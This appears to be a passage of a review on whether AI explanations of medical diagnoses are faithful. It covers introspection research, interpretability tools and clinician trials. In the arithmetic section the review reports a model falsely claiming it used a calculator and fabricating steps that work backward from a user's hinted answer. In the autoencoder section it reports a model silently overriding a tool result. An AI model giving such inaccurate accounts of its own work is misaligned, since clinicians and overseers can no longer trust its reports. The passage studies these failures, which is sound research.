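The effect depended on how the researchers trained the model. Besides training it on explanations, they penalised it for moving too far from its original answers. Without that penalty, its behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the old model better than the new one. Guo and colleagues think the training examples must stay mostly correct for the model as it changes. In one experiment, the effect appeared when about 70% of the examples matched the model's current behaviour and vanished at 60%. Training Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour still produced explanations that fitted Qwen best, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

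They also found signs that the model used some of the same mechanisms to produce its answers and its explanations. When they copied activations from one question into another, the correlation between changes in the model's answer and changes in its explanation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

The finding would matter to a hospital whose supplier regularly updates a diagnostic model, because explanations that do not keep up with the updates will become wrong without anyone noticing. But each of Guo's models was trained and tested on only one task, with one kind of cue, and the question named that cue. Many things can influence a diagnosis, including some that nobody has thought to ask about.

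### The dispute over introspection

Accurate self-reports do not prove that a model observes its own computation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense requires a report to depend on the model's internal state in a way that no one could work out from the input alone. They also require the model to represent something about that state, such as the fact that its answer was a guess, rather than just use the state to produce an output. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold might be right every time, but we would not say it was introspecting.

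Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In the first, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the words of the input did as well or better, so the models could have succeeded by using patterns in the text.

In the second, researchers added a pattern of activations for some concept while a model was running and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often did and seldom raised false alarms. Singh and colleagues then added a condition in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. The models frequently reported this as an injected thought too. Even when they could choose "manipulated text", they did not reliably distinguish the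 two. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models cannot introspect. Their criticism applies less to Plunkett's experiment, which they credit with strong controls. Because the weights were random, GPT-4o could not have guessed them from the input. But the training that taught it to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it a description of Macbeth's preferences, which it could recall without examining how it was choosing. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they did not test for introspection.

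Someone who wants a faithful explanation of a diagnosis need not care at first whether the model examined its internal state or recalled a stored description, as long as the report matches what drives the output. The difference matters when the model changes, because a stored description may then be out of date. Guo's results suggest that a trained model's reports can keep up with such changes, and the shared machinery is the sort of internal evidence that Singh and colleagues ask for. That evidence does not meet their second condition, because a model could predict its answer by repeating the same computation without representing anything about it. Guo and colleagues do not claim that their models are aware of their own thinking.

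## Reading the reasons inside the network

Researchers can examine the activations that led to a language model's answer instead of relying on the model's own account of its reasoning. However, few of these numbers mean anything on their own.

### Finding readable parts

A network's individual units, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, such as pregnancy and legal contracts. This is probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) got around this by training a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first.

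Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers called MLPs, which process the information at each token. The imitation replaces the neurons in the MLPs with a far larger number of units, of which only about a hundred are active at any token. Researchers call these units features, although here the word means a pattern inside the network, not a fact in a patient's record. Training minimises

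$$\sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \tanh(c\,\|W_i\|\,a_i)$$

where $y^\ell$ is the output of the original MLP in layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the imitation's version. The activation of feature $i$ is $a_i$, the strength of its outgoing connections is $\|W_i\|$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The first sum penalises poor imitation. The function tanh is 0 for an inactive feature and close to 1 for a very active one, so the second sum roughly counts the active features and keeps their number down.

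To label a feature, researchers collect passages of text that activate it and look for what the passages have in common. This method is error-prone even for arithmetic. From example texts alone, researchers thought one feature was for any sum ending in 5. When they tested it on every pair of two-digit numbers, they found it was for adding a 6 and a 9.

### Tracing one answer

The imitation is not accurate enough to replace the original. The largest imitation of a small test model chose the same next token as that model on only half of the prompts in a test set that excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore copy the original's attention weights and add a correction wherever the imitation differs from the original. With these changes, the imitation gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.

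A program next calculates how much each active feature $s$ contributed to each later feature $t$:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection from $s$ to $t$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three features feed into a feature for a disease. The pregnancy feature has an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 1.5, high blood pressure has 1 and 1.2, and headache has 1 and 0.3. Multiplying each pair gives contributions of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.3, so two-thirds of the total of 4.5 comes from pregnancy.

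The network of all these contributions is called an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The program removes the least influential parts, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then manually group features with similar meanings.

The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the corresponding activations in the original. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, released by the AI company Anthropic in 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The graph contained features for Texas, which the prompt did not mention. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated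 ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. It had evidently used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

### A diagnosis in steps

Lindsey and colleagues then gave the model the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The researchers asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its answer was visual disturbances, and its second choice was protein in the urine.

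Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure. The prompt does not contain the word, but features for preeclampsia were active while the model chose its answer. Pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. The preeclampsia features activated features for further symptoms of the disease, including the two that the model suggested. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which also cause pain in that part of the abdomen, were active at the same time.

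When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms became inactive and the model suggested asking about decreased appetite. That question fits gallbladder disease, the other possible diagnosis. General damage to the network would probably not produce such a sensible alternative, so this is good evidence that the model's original answer depended on the preeclampsia features.

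This is close to a doctor's explanation, which gives a leading diagnosis, the findings behind it, a competing diagnosis, and a question that would help decide between them. The model's written rationale also included preeclampsia, so here the written reason matched the internal one. The graph adds the relative weight of the findings. Judgement analysis would need dozens of cases to estimate those weights for a doctor.

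The experiment also avoids a problem with Bolla's deletion tests, which could not remove a conclusion that the model had drawn itself. Suppressing features can remove such a conclusion while leaving every fact about the patient in place.

In a second, less clear case, a 45-year-old man had been tired and mildly breathless for a month, and his ankles swelled by evening. The model suggested asking about chest pain. Its written rationale was that the answer would change the diagnostic approach and its urgency. This is sound, because chest pain is more typical of a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply than of heart failure.

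The graph contained features for both conditions. Swollen ankles and breathlessness activated the features for heart failure, as they should. But the features for a blocked blood supply received only weak input from any of the man's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was in the two conditions or had simply associated heart trouble with chest pain. They also could not tell whether the danger of a blockage had influenced the choice. A doctor who read only the rationale would think the model had made a comparison that the graph does not confirm.

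### False accounts of arithmetic

In two other cases, the model's account of its own work was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. The graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One produced a rough estimate of 92 from a number near 36 and a number near 60. The other used the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9, to get the last digit of the sum, 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

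When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition by different processes. Its training text is full of people explaining how to carry the 1, but it had no comparable examples of its own method. Nisbett and Wilson explained shoppers' false reasons in much the same way, but here the researchers could inspect the calculation that the model's explanation left out.

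The false account did no harm here, because the school method gives the same answer. In the other case, the written steps hid where the answer came from. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the model cannot calculate that cosine directly. When given only the problem, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though one may have taken place without appearing in the graph.

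The researchers then told the model that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. This time the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and got 4. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps led to those instead. For comparison, they gave the model a problem it could do, the square root of 0.64. Wrong suggestions did not change its final answer, and the graph showed it taking the square root of 64.

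Both sets of steps look like ordinary working. The hints planted in Afolabi's medical questions may have produced backward reasoning too, but nobody traced those answers. Changing the suggested answer is enough to expose such a problem, while the graph also shows how the model reached the false step.

### Gaps in the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why the model used the suggested answer. Their graphs take the attention weights as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues found cases where this made a graph almost useless. In one case, the model was asked when the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to features that mark option B as the correct answer, but it did not show how the model determined that B was correct. Many tests of medical models also use multiple-choice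 questions.

Another gap is that nobody can interpret the corrections that make the imitation's output match the original's. When Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why the model refused a request typed in scrambled letters, they found almost only corrections on the scrambled words. Graphs also leave out inactive features unless researchers add them. If a doctor asks why a model never considered a blood clot, an ordinary graph can't explain why the relevant feature stayed inactive.

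An imitation can also produce the right output through steps that the original network does not use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the type of imitation used in these studies on a small logical network whose workings were known. The imitation sometimes replaced a chain of steps with direct connections from input to output, and the penalty on active features encouraged this. In a medical case, such an error would hide the disease and connect the symptoms directly to the next question. The preeclampsia graph did show the intermediate step, and suppressing that step changed the answer, so this error is not a reason to doubt that result. But a step missing from a graph may still have taken place in the model.

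The tests on the original model are also coarse. Researchers usually suppress a whole group of features at once, often by forcing them to a negative value, which is more drastic than switching them off. Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effects on layers shortly after the suppressed features fairly well, but their predictions were much less accurate for layers much further on.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even their graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. A trained person needs one or two hours to understand a graph in outline, plus time for the tests. That may be worthwhile when investigating a serious error, but it is too slow for routine diagnoses.

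### Translating activations into sentences

A faster approach is to have a language model describe the activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a model to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The first copy receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a few short passages describing them. The second copy receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training both copies reduces the error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$, where $h$ is the original list of numbers and $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one.

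Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers could not train the first copy on correct answers. Rebuilding gives them something to score instead. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{E\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. If that error is 10 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions missed a fifth to two-fifths of the variation.

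The score does not require readable English. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text that the second copy could still decode. The researchers therefore began by training the first copy on summaries of the preceding text, then penalised it for drifting too far from that style.

The descriptions have led to discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The autoencoder's text mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found translated questions paired with untranslated answers.

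In another case, someone had rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on its own answer, and an attribution graph supported this interpretation. A hospital would want to know if a model had ignored a laboratory result in the same way, even if the result was wrong.

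But the descriptions contain many false statements. For a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, the autoencoder's description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. In one test, a separate language model used only the description to answer questions about the original text, such as its topic or sentiment. Another test checked each claim in the description against the text.

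| Model described | Questions answered correctly from the description | Claims that the text did not support or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The last column probably overstates the problem for our purposes. A description of the pregnant woman's case that mentioned preeclampsia might count as unsupported because the text never names the disease, even though this is what a reader would want to learn about the model. But invented facts are still errors. For a sentence about a singer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description called him Kristopher Ellis, then gave him two other names.

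Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method. They got these results by checking claims about the text the model was reading. Claims about the model's own reasoning can't be checked against the text, so the error rates from these checks do not transfer directly to them.

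### Identifying without explaining

A description can contain false details and still allow the second copy to rebuild the activations. Suppose the first copy mentions a particular Korean king whenever a text is about Korean history, even if the text doesn't mention him. The second copy will learn to turn his name into the activations for Korean history, and the score will be good. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rebuilding an activation shows only that the description contains enough information to identify it, not that the description is correct about what the activation does.

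They compare this with the faithfulness problem in written reasoning and with people's mistaken reports about themselves. They prefer the standard used in the Dallas experiment, where the researchers changed an internal state and the model's answer could have proved them wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing a description of a model's activations could change its output. They edited a description so that the planned rhyme was "mouse" instead of "rabbit", rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In a second experiment, the instructions rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state affected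 the choice, but say it might be a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and that the edit would have the same effect in each case.

Training for reconstruction does not seem to reduce the false claims. In Lek's experiments with three models, false claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the rate by adding a short final stage of training in which another language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

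Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions could reveal that a hint had changed an answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then another question with the square on a wrong option. When the model answered wrongly, they removed the misleading square to check whether it had caused the error, and asked a language model to judge this from the autoencoder's description. The judgements became more accurate early in training, but neither further training nor the improved design helped after that.

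One possible reason is that activations record what a network computed from the input it received and may contain little information about what it would have done with a different input. If so, even a fully accurate description of the activations will not be enough to answer counterfactual questions well.

The descriptions are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI investigator had to find out why a deliberately corrupted model behaved oddly. When the investigator had no access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% without one.

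### What a model is poised to say

The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), produces a list of words instead of sentences. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the activations would affect the model's tendency to output each word in its vocabulary, now or later in the text. The calculation uses gradients, as a heat map does, and averages them over many places in a thousand prompts:

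$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations after layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list after the last layer at token $t'$, which is either $t$ or a later token. The function norm rescales final activations, and the matrix $W_U$ turns them into scores for words.

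The averaging matters because a concept can affect the output differently in different texts. In a question about how many legs a spider has, activations that represent a spider make the model more likely to output "8". In most other texts, they tend to make the word "spider" more likely instead. Averaging over many prompts keeps the connection to "spider" and mostly removes the connection to "8". The lens therefore lists concepts that the model could name, even if it never does.

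In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers edited these concepts. They asked Claude to think of a sport without naming it, and the lens showed "soccer". After they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had identified the rugby pattern by its tendency to make the model say "rugby".

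In another, more convincing experiment, the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the lens showed "spider" partway through the computation. Replacing the spider pattern with the ant pattern changed the answer from 8 to 6. The ant pattern has no general tendency to produce the word "6", so the model must have used the concept "ant" in its next step. Similarly, replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency.

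The patterns the lens picks out, which Anthropic calls the J-space, make up less than a tenth of the network's activity. When the researchers deleted the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero.

Any damage to a network might affect hard tasks more than easy ones, so an experiment with a Spanish passage is more informative. The researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When questioned, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish.

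### Comparison with an expert's knowledge

The idea of a workspace comes from a theory of the human brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run without our awareness, and we become aware of information when it enters a small shared channel that makes it available for speech, planning and reasoning. Anthropic invited two neuroscientists who developed the theory, Dehaene and Naccache, to assess the findings. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues see close parallels in the J-space, including its limited capacity and the use of one concept for many tasks.

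They also list differences between the model and the human brain. Human working memory holds three or four items, while the J-space seems to hold about 25 concepts, though later analysis suggested that these form only about six separate ideas. The brain keeps information active through loops between regions, while a language model passes it forward through its layers and can only loop back by writing another token. In people, information either enters awareness or does not, and the evidence for such a sharp threshold in the model is preliminary. The neuroscientists' questions prompted some of the additional experiments, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind separately reproduced some of the findings on an open model.

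The part of the comparison that is useful for explanations is the distinction between what a system can report and what it does automatically. Claude used its knowledge of Spanish to write the next sentence of a text while giving a false answer about which language the text was in. Similarly, a radiologist's first impression of a mammogram can be better than chance even when the radiologist cannot point to the abnormality. Dehaene and colleagues say that people often invent accounts of their own mental processes, and they suggest that Claude's description of how it added 36 and 59 is a similar case. They note that the evidence for this is still limited.

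What appears in a model's J-space can depend on the task. Claude tracks how many characters it has written on a line, which helps it decide when to start a new one. This count does not normally appear in the J-space, but it does when Claude is asked for it. People cannot always report the information they use, even when asked, as the radiologists' first impressions show.

Bazzani and Mossing found a closer parallel to tacit knowledge. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what a writer's native language was. The model usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations, written by an autoencoder, than when it read the original text. Its activations apparently contained information that it could not easily use in its answers. Some of the improvement may have come from the autoencoder, which is itself a language model and could have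 added its own inferences. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, did much better from the text alone, so this kind of hidden knowledge may shrink as models improve.

A concept can also go unmentioned because nobody has asked about it. In one example from Anthropic, a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a medicine, apparently unaware of the danger. The lens showed "WARNING" and "dangerous" while Claude was still reading the message. Claude was more like a doctor who has noticed something alarming but not yet spoken than one who cannot say what looks wrong. From such a word, a hospital could learn that the model had registered the danger, but not which part of the message had led to it.

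We cannot tell from these experiments whether a medical model's diagnosis would pass through its J-space. The preeclampsia answer required an intermediate conclusion, and performance on that kind of task fell when researchers deleted the J-space. But the model could still answer multiple-choice questions after the deletion, so a model might pass a medical exam largely by processes it cannot report. The basic lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens, and many disease names take several.

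The clinical evidence for all these methods is thin. Lindsey and colleagues examined four short, text-only cases with textbook symptoms, and warn that their results do not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert. To study an X-ray classifier in the same way, researchers would have to train a new imitation of that network and then label its features, some of which might not match any sign radiologists have a name for.

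## Whether explanations help doctors and patients

A doctor may want a network to explain its diagnosis so that the doctor can catch its mistakes or learn when to rely on it. The doctor may also have to justify a treatment to the patient, and a patient who disagrees with a decision needs grounds for contesting it. An explanation might teach either of them something about the disease as well.

An explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another. Doctors need a faithful explanation to catch a mistake, since an unfaithful one could leave out the marker or tube that produced the output. A doctor justifying a treatment needs reasons that are true of the patient, and may find them on the X-ray without knowing how the network works. A patient may need only a counterfactual to contest a decision. As Oh and Jin argue, nobody can learn how a disease works from a faithful explanation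 alone.

Nearly all the experiments study mistakes and how much clinicians rely on a network. In a typical experiment, clinicians diagnose cases with the network's help, and the researchers compare their accuracy with and without explanations.

### Persuading doctors and informing them

Better accuracy in such an experiment does not prove that the explanations helped anyone spot mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a classifier each assess 100 patients for pneumonia, and their answers differ for 30. The classifier is right in 20 of these cases and the doctor in the other 10. If the doctor switches to the classifier's answer in 60% of the disagreements, without being able to tell good advice from bad, the doctor corrects 12 mistakes and makes 6 new ones, a net gain of 6 correct diagnoses.

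If an explanation is only persuasive, the doctor might switch to the classifier's diagnosis in 80% of the disagreements, correcting 16 mistakes and making 8 new ones. If it is informative, the doctor might switch 80% of the time when the classifier is right but only 40% of the time when it is wrong. The table shows the net number of patients who gain a correct diagnosis. The last column is for a poor classifier, which is right in only 10 of the 30 disagreements.

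| The doctor switches in | Good classifier | Poor classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of disagreements | +6 | −6 |
| 80% of disagreements | +8 | −8 |
| 80% when the classifier is right, 40% when it is wrong | +12 | 0 |

An explanation that only persuades doctors to follow a classifier's advice improves their accuracy if the classifier is good and reduces it if the classifier is poor. To find out whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes, researchers therefore have to include enough cases with wrong advice and analyze those cases separately.

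### A trial with biased advice

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

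The clinicians first judged two patients unaided. They then saw a model's predictions for six more patients, and a random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six patients, and models that the researchers had deliberately biased made the rest. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much this changed, in percentage points.

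| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard predictions and heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions and heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points (the figures in the table are rounded), with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore does not rule out a useful benefit, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians clearly worse off than with no model. For the standard model, the extra 1.5 points with heat maps are weak evidence of a benefit, because about two-thirds of each confidence interval overlaps with the other.

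The heat maps in this study were unusually likely to reveal the bias. The map for the age-biased model highlighted bones, whose density falls with age, and left the lungs mostly uncoloured, whereas in Chapagai's study the maps for wrong diagnoses looked just like the maps for correct ones. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. To see the problem, a clinician would have to know that bones reveal a patient's age and guess that the model was using age in place of signs of infection.

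The clinicians saw only three biased predictions, so they had little opportunity to notice a pattern. A doctor who used the same model for months might realise, even without heat maps, that it diagnosed pneumonia in every 85-year-old, but by then the bias would have affected many patients.

### Neurosurgeons and brain tumours

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, more than half of them still in training, to judge 25 brain scans. The neurosurgeons had to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of a common type of brain tumour, from lower grades. For each scan, they gave their own answer, then could change it after seeing the network's answer and again after seeing a heat map.

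Their average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the network's answer and 88.5% with the heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map amounts to about one more correct scan for every five people and could easily be chance. The network alone scored 88.0%. The researchers had compared 16 methods of making heat maps and chosen the one that best matched the network's behaviour, so they had not picked a poor kind of map.

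The neurosurgeons improved mainly by moving towards the network's answers. They changed their own answers only when they disagreed with it, and the heat maps did little to help them tell when it was wrong. They rated how well each map agreed with their own judgement, from 0 to 10. The average was 3.1 for one scan that the network graded correctly and 6.7 for another that it graded wrongly. A neurosurgeon who trusted the network only when its map looked sensible would have made the wrong choice both times. Jin and colleagues blame the maps' failure to describe clinical features, without which a bright area does not explain a particular grade.

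### Dating a pregnancy

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. A prototype network gave its own estimate and, in the final stage, also showed similar parts of earlier images. Each participant judged 65 images at each stage.

The participants' average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the network's estimates and 14.3 days with the explanations as well. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and with ten participants only a large improvement would have been. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying its estimates every time.

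Nicolson and colleagues measured how much the estimates influenced people with a quantity called the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{network's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, again not a significant change. A weight of 0.65 means that a sonographer who first estimated 200 days, then saw the network's estimate of 220, would settle on 213, which is 13/20 of the way.

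Giving the network a high weight is good only when it is more accurate than the participant, so the researchers also counted how often participants relied on the network when it was better than they were or ignored it when it was worse. They did so 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could also be due to chance.

Individual participants differed widely from these averages. One agreed with the network on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. Another went from 97% to 69%, and two agreed with it every time at both stages. Some participants became less accurate when they saw the explanations. One wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but neither age nor experience predicted who they would be, so a hospital could not have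 used either to choose in advance which staff should see explanations.

The task was also artificial. Sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, and nobody had trained these participants to judge gestational age by eye. They may have deferred to the network more than they would in their usual work.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

The best-known positive results come from dermatology. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms, naming the established signs of melanoma it detects and showing where they are. Dermatologists trusted this system more than one that gave only a diagnosis, and were more confident in their own diagnoses.

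Trust and confidence are not evidence of better diagnosis. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues conceded in a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), that such ratings may partly reflect a wish to meet expectations. They had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas, and measured each dermatologist's accuracy as the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles correctly identified. Accuracy was 79.9% with plain AI and 82.7% with explanations. The difference is statistically significant but small, about half an image per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

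The dermatologists always saw the images with plain AI first, then the same images with explanations, so part of the improvement may have come from a second look. The order is a bigger problem in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, which reports that Grad-CAM heat maps raised radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and cut their reading time by about a quarter. But the study had only three radiologists. They had already read every scan without the map, and people usually read a scan faster the second time.

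The strongest evidence that heat maps can help comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which avoided this problem by comparing separate groups. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 79.1% accurate with a network's predictions alone and 83.8% accurate with heat maps as well. Both groups detected the same share of the lesions, so the group with heat maps must have raised fewer false alarms. That group was also more likely to follow the network when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, so the heat maps informed the radiologists and did not just persuade them.

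Reviews of the whole field also lean towards a positive answer. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, examined 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or ways of communicating uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, the researchers reported that these made the system easier to interpret and improved diagnosis. In 22, some of which were also among the 38, the format of the explanation mattered, and some formats increased mental effort or made people rely on the system too much. These counts don't show how large the benefits were. Strong and colleagues also found that most researchers measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients.

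### Why the results differ

Differences in expertise may help explain the mixed results. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which explanations helped non-specialists read X-rays but did not significantly help specialists. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a system that recommends insulin doses and explains them. Junior clinicians chose doses more accurately with its help, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, though both groups became more confident. Non-specialists have more room to improve, but they are also less able to recognise a bad explanation. Most of the clinicians in Jabbour's trial worked in general hospital medicine, and the heat maps did not protect them from the model's errors.

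The kind of explanation probably matters too. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In several, explanations that used examples or named concepts improved both clinicians' opinions and their decisions. Heat maps and similar methods more often improved opinions, and their effects on decisions were unclear. The reviewers call this evidence fragile and rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. The dermatologists' results fit this pattern, but the results of Senoner and of Nicolson, whose prototypes showed examples, do not.

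An explanation helps a doctor catch only the mistakes it exposes. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists assessed how far cancers had spread. One type of explanation helped them check individual lesions, and so notice when the system had marked the wrong spot, but it did not help them check how the system had got from the lesions to a stage. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heat map alone did not help radiologists assess suspicious breast lesions, partly because it highlighted the edges of the lesion while they were studying the lesion itself. A heat map combined with a statement of the system's certainty raised accuracy by 2.8%. The statement of certainty may account for most of that gain, since it had the greatest influence on whether radiologists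 changed a diagnosis.

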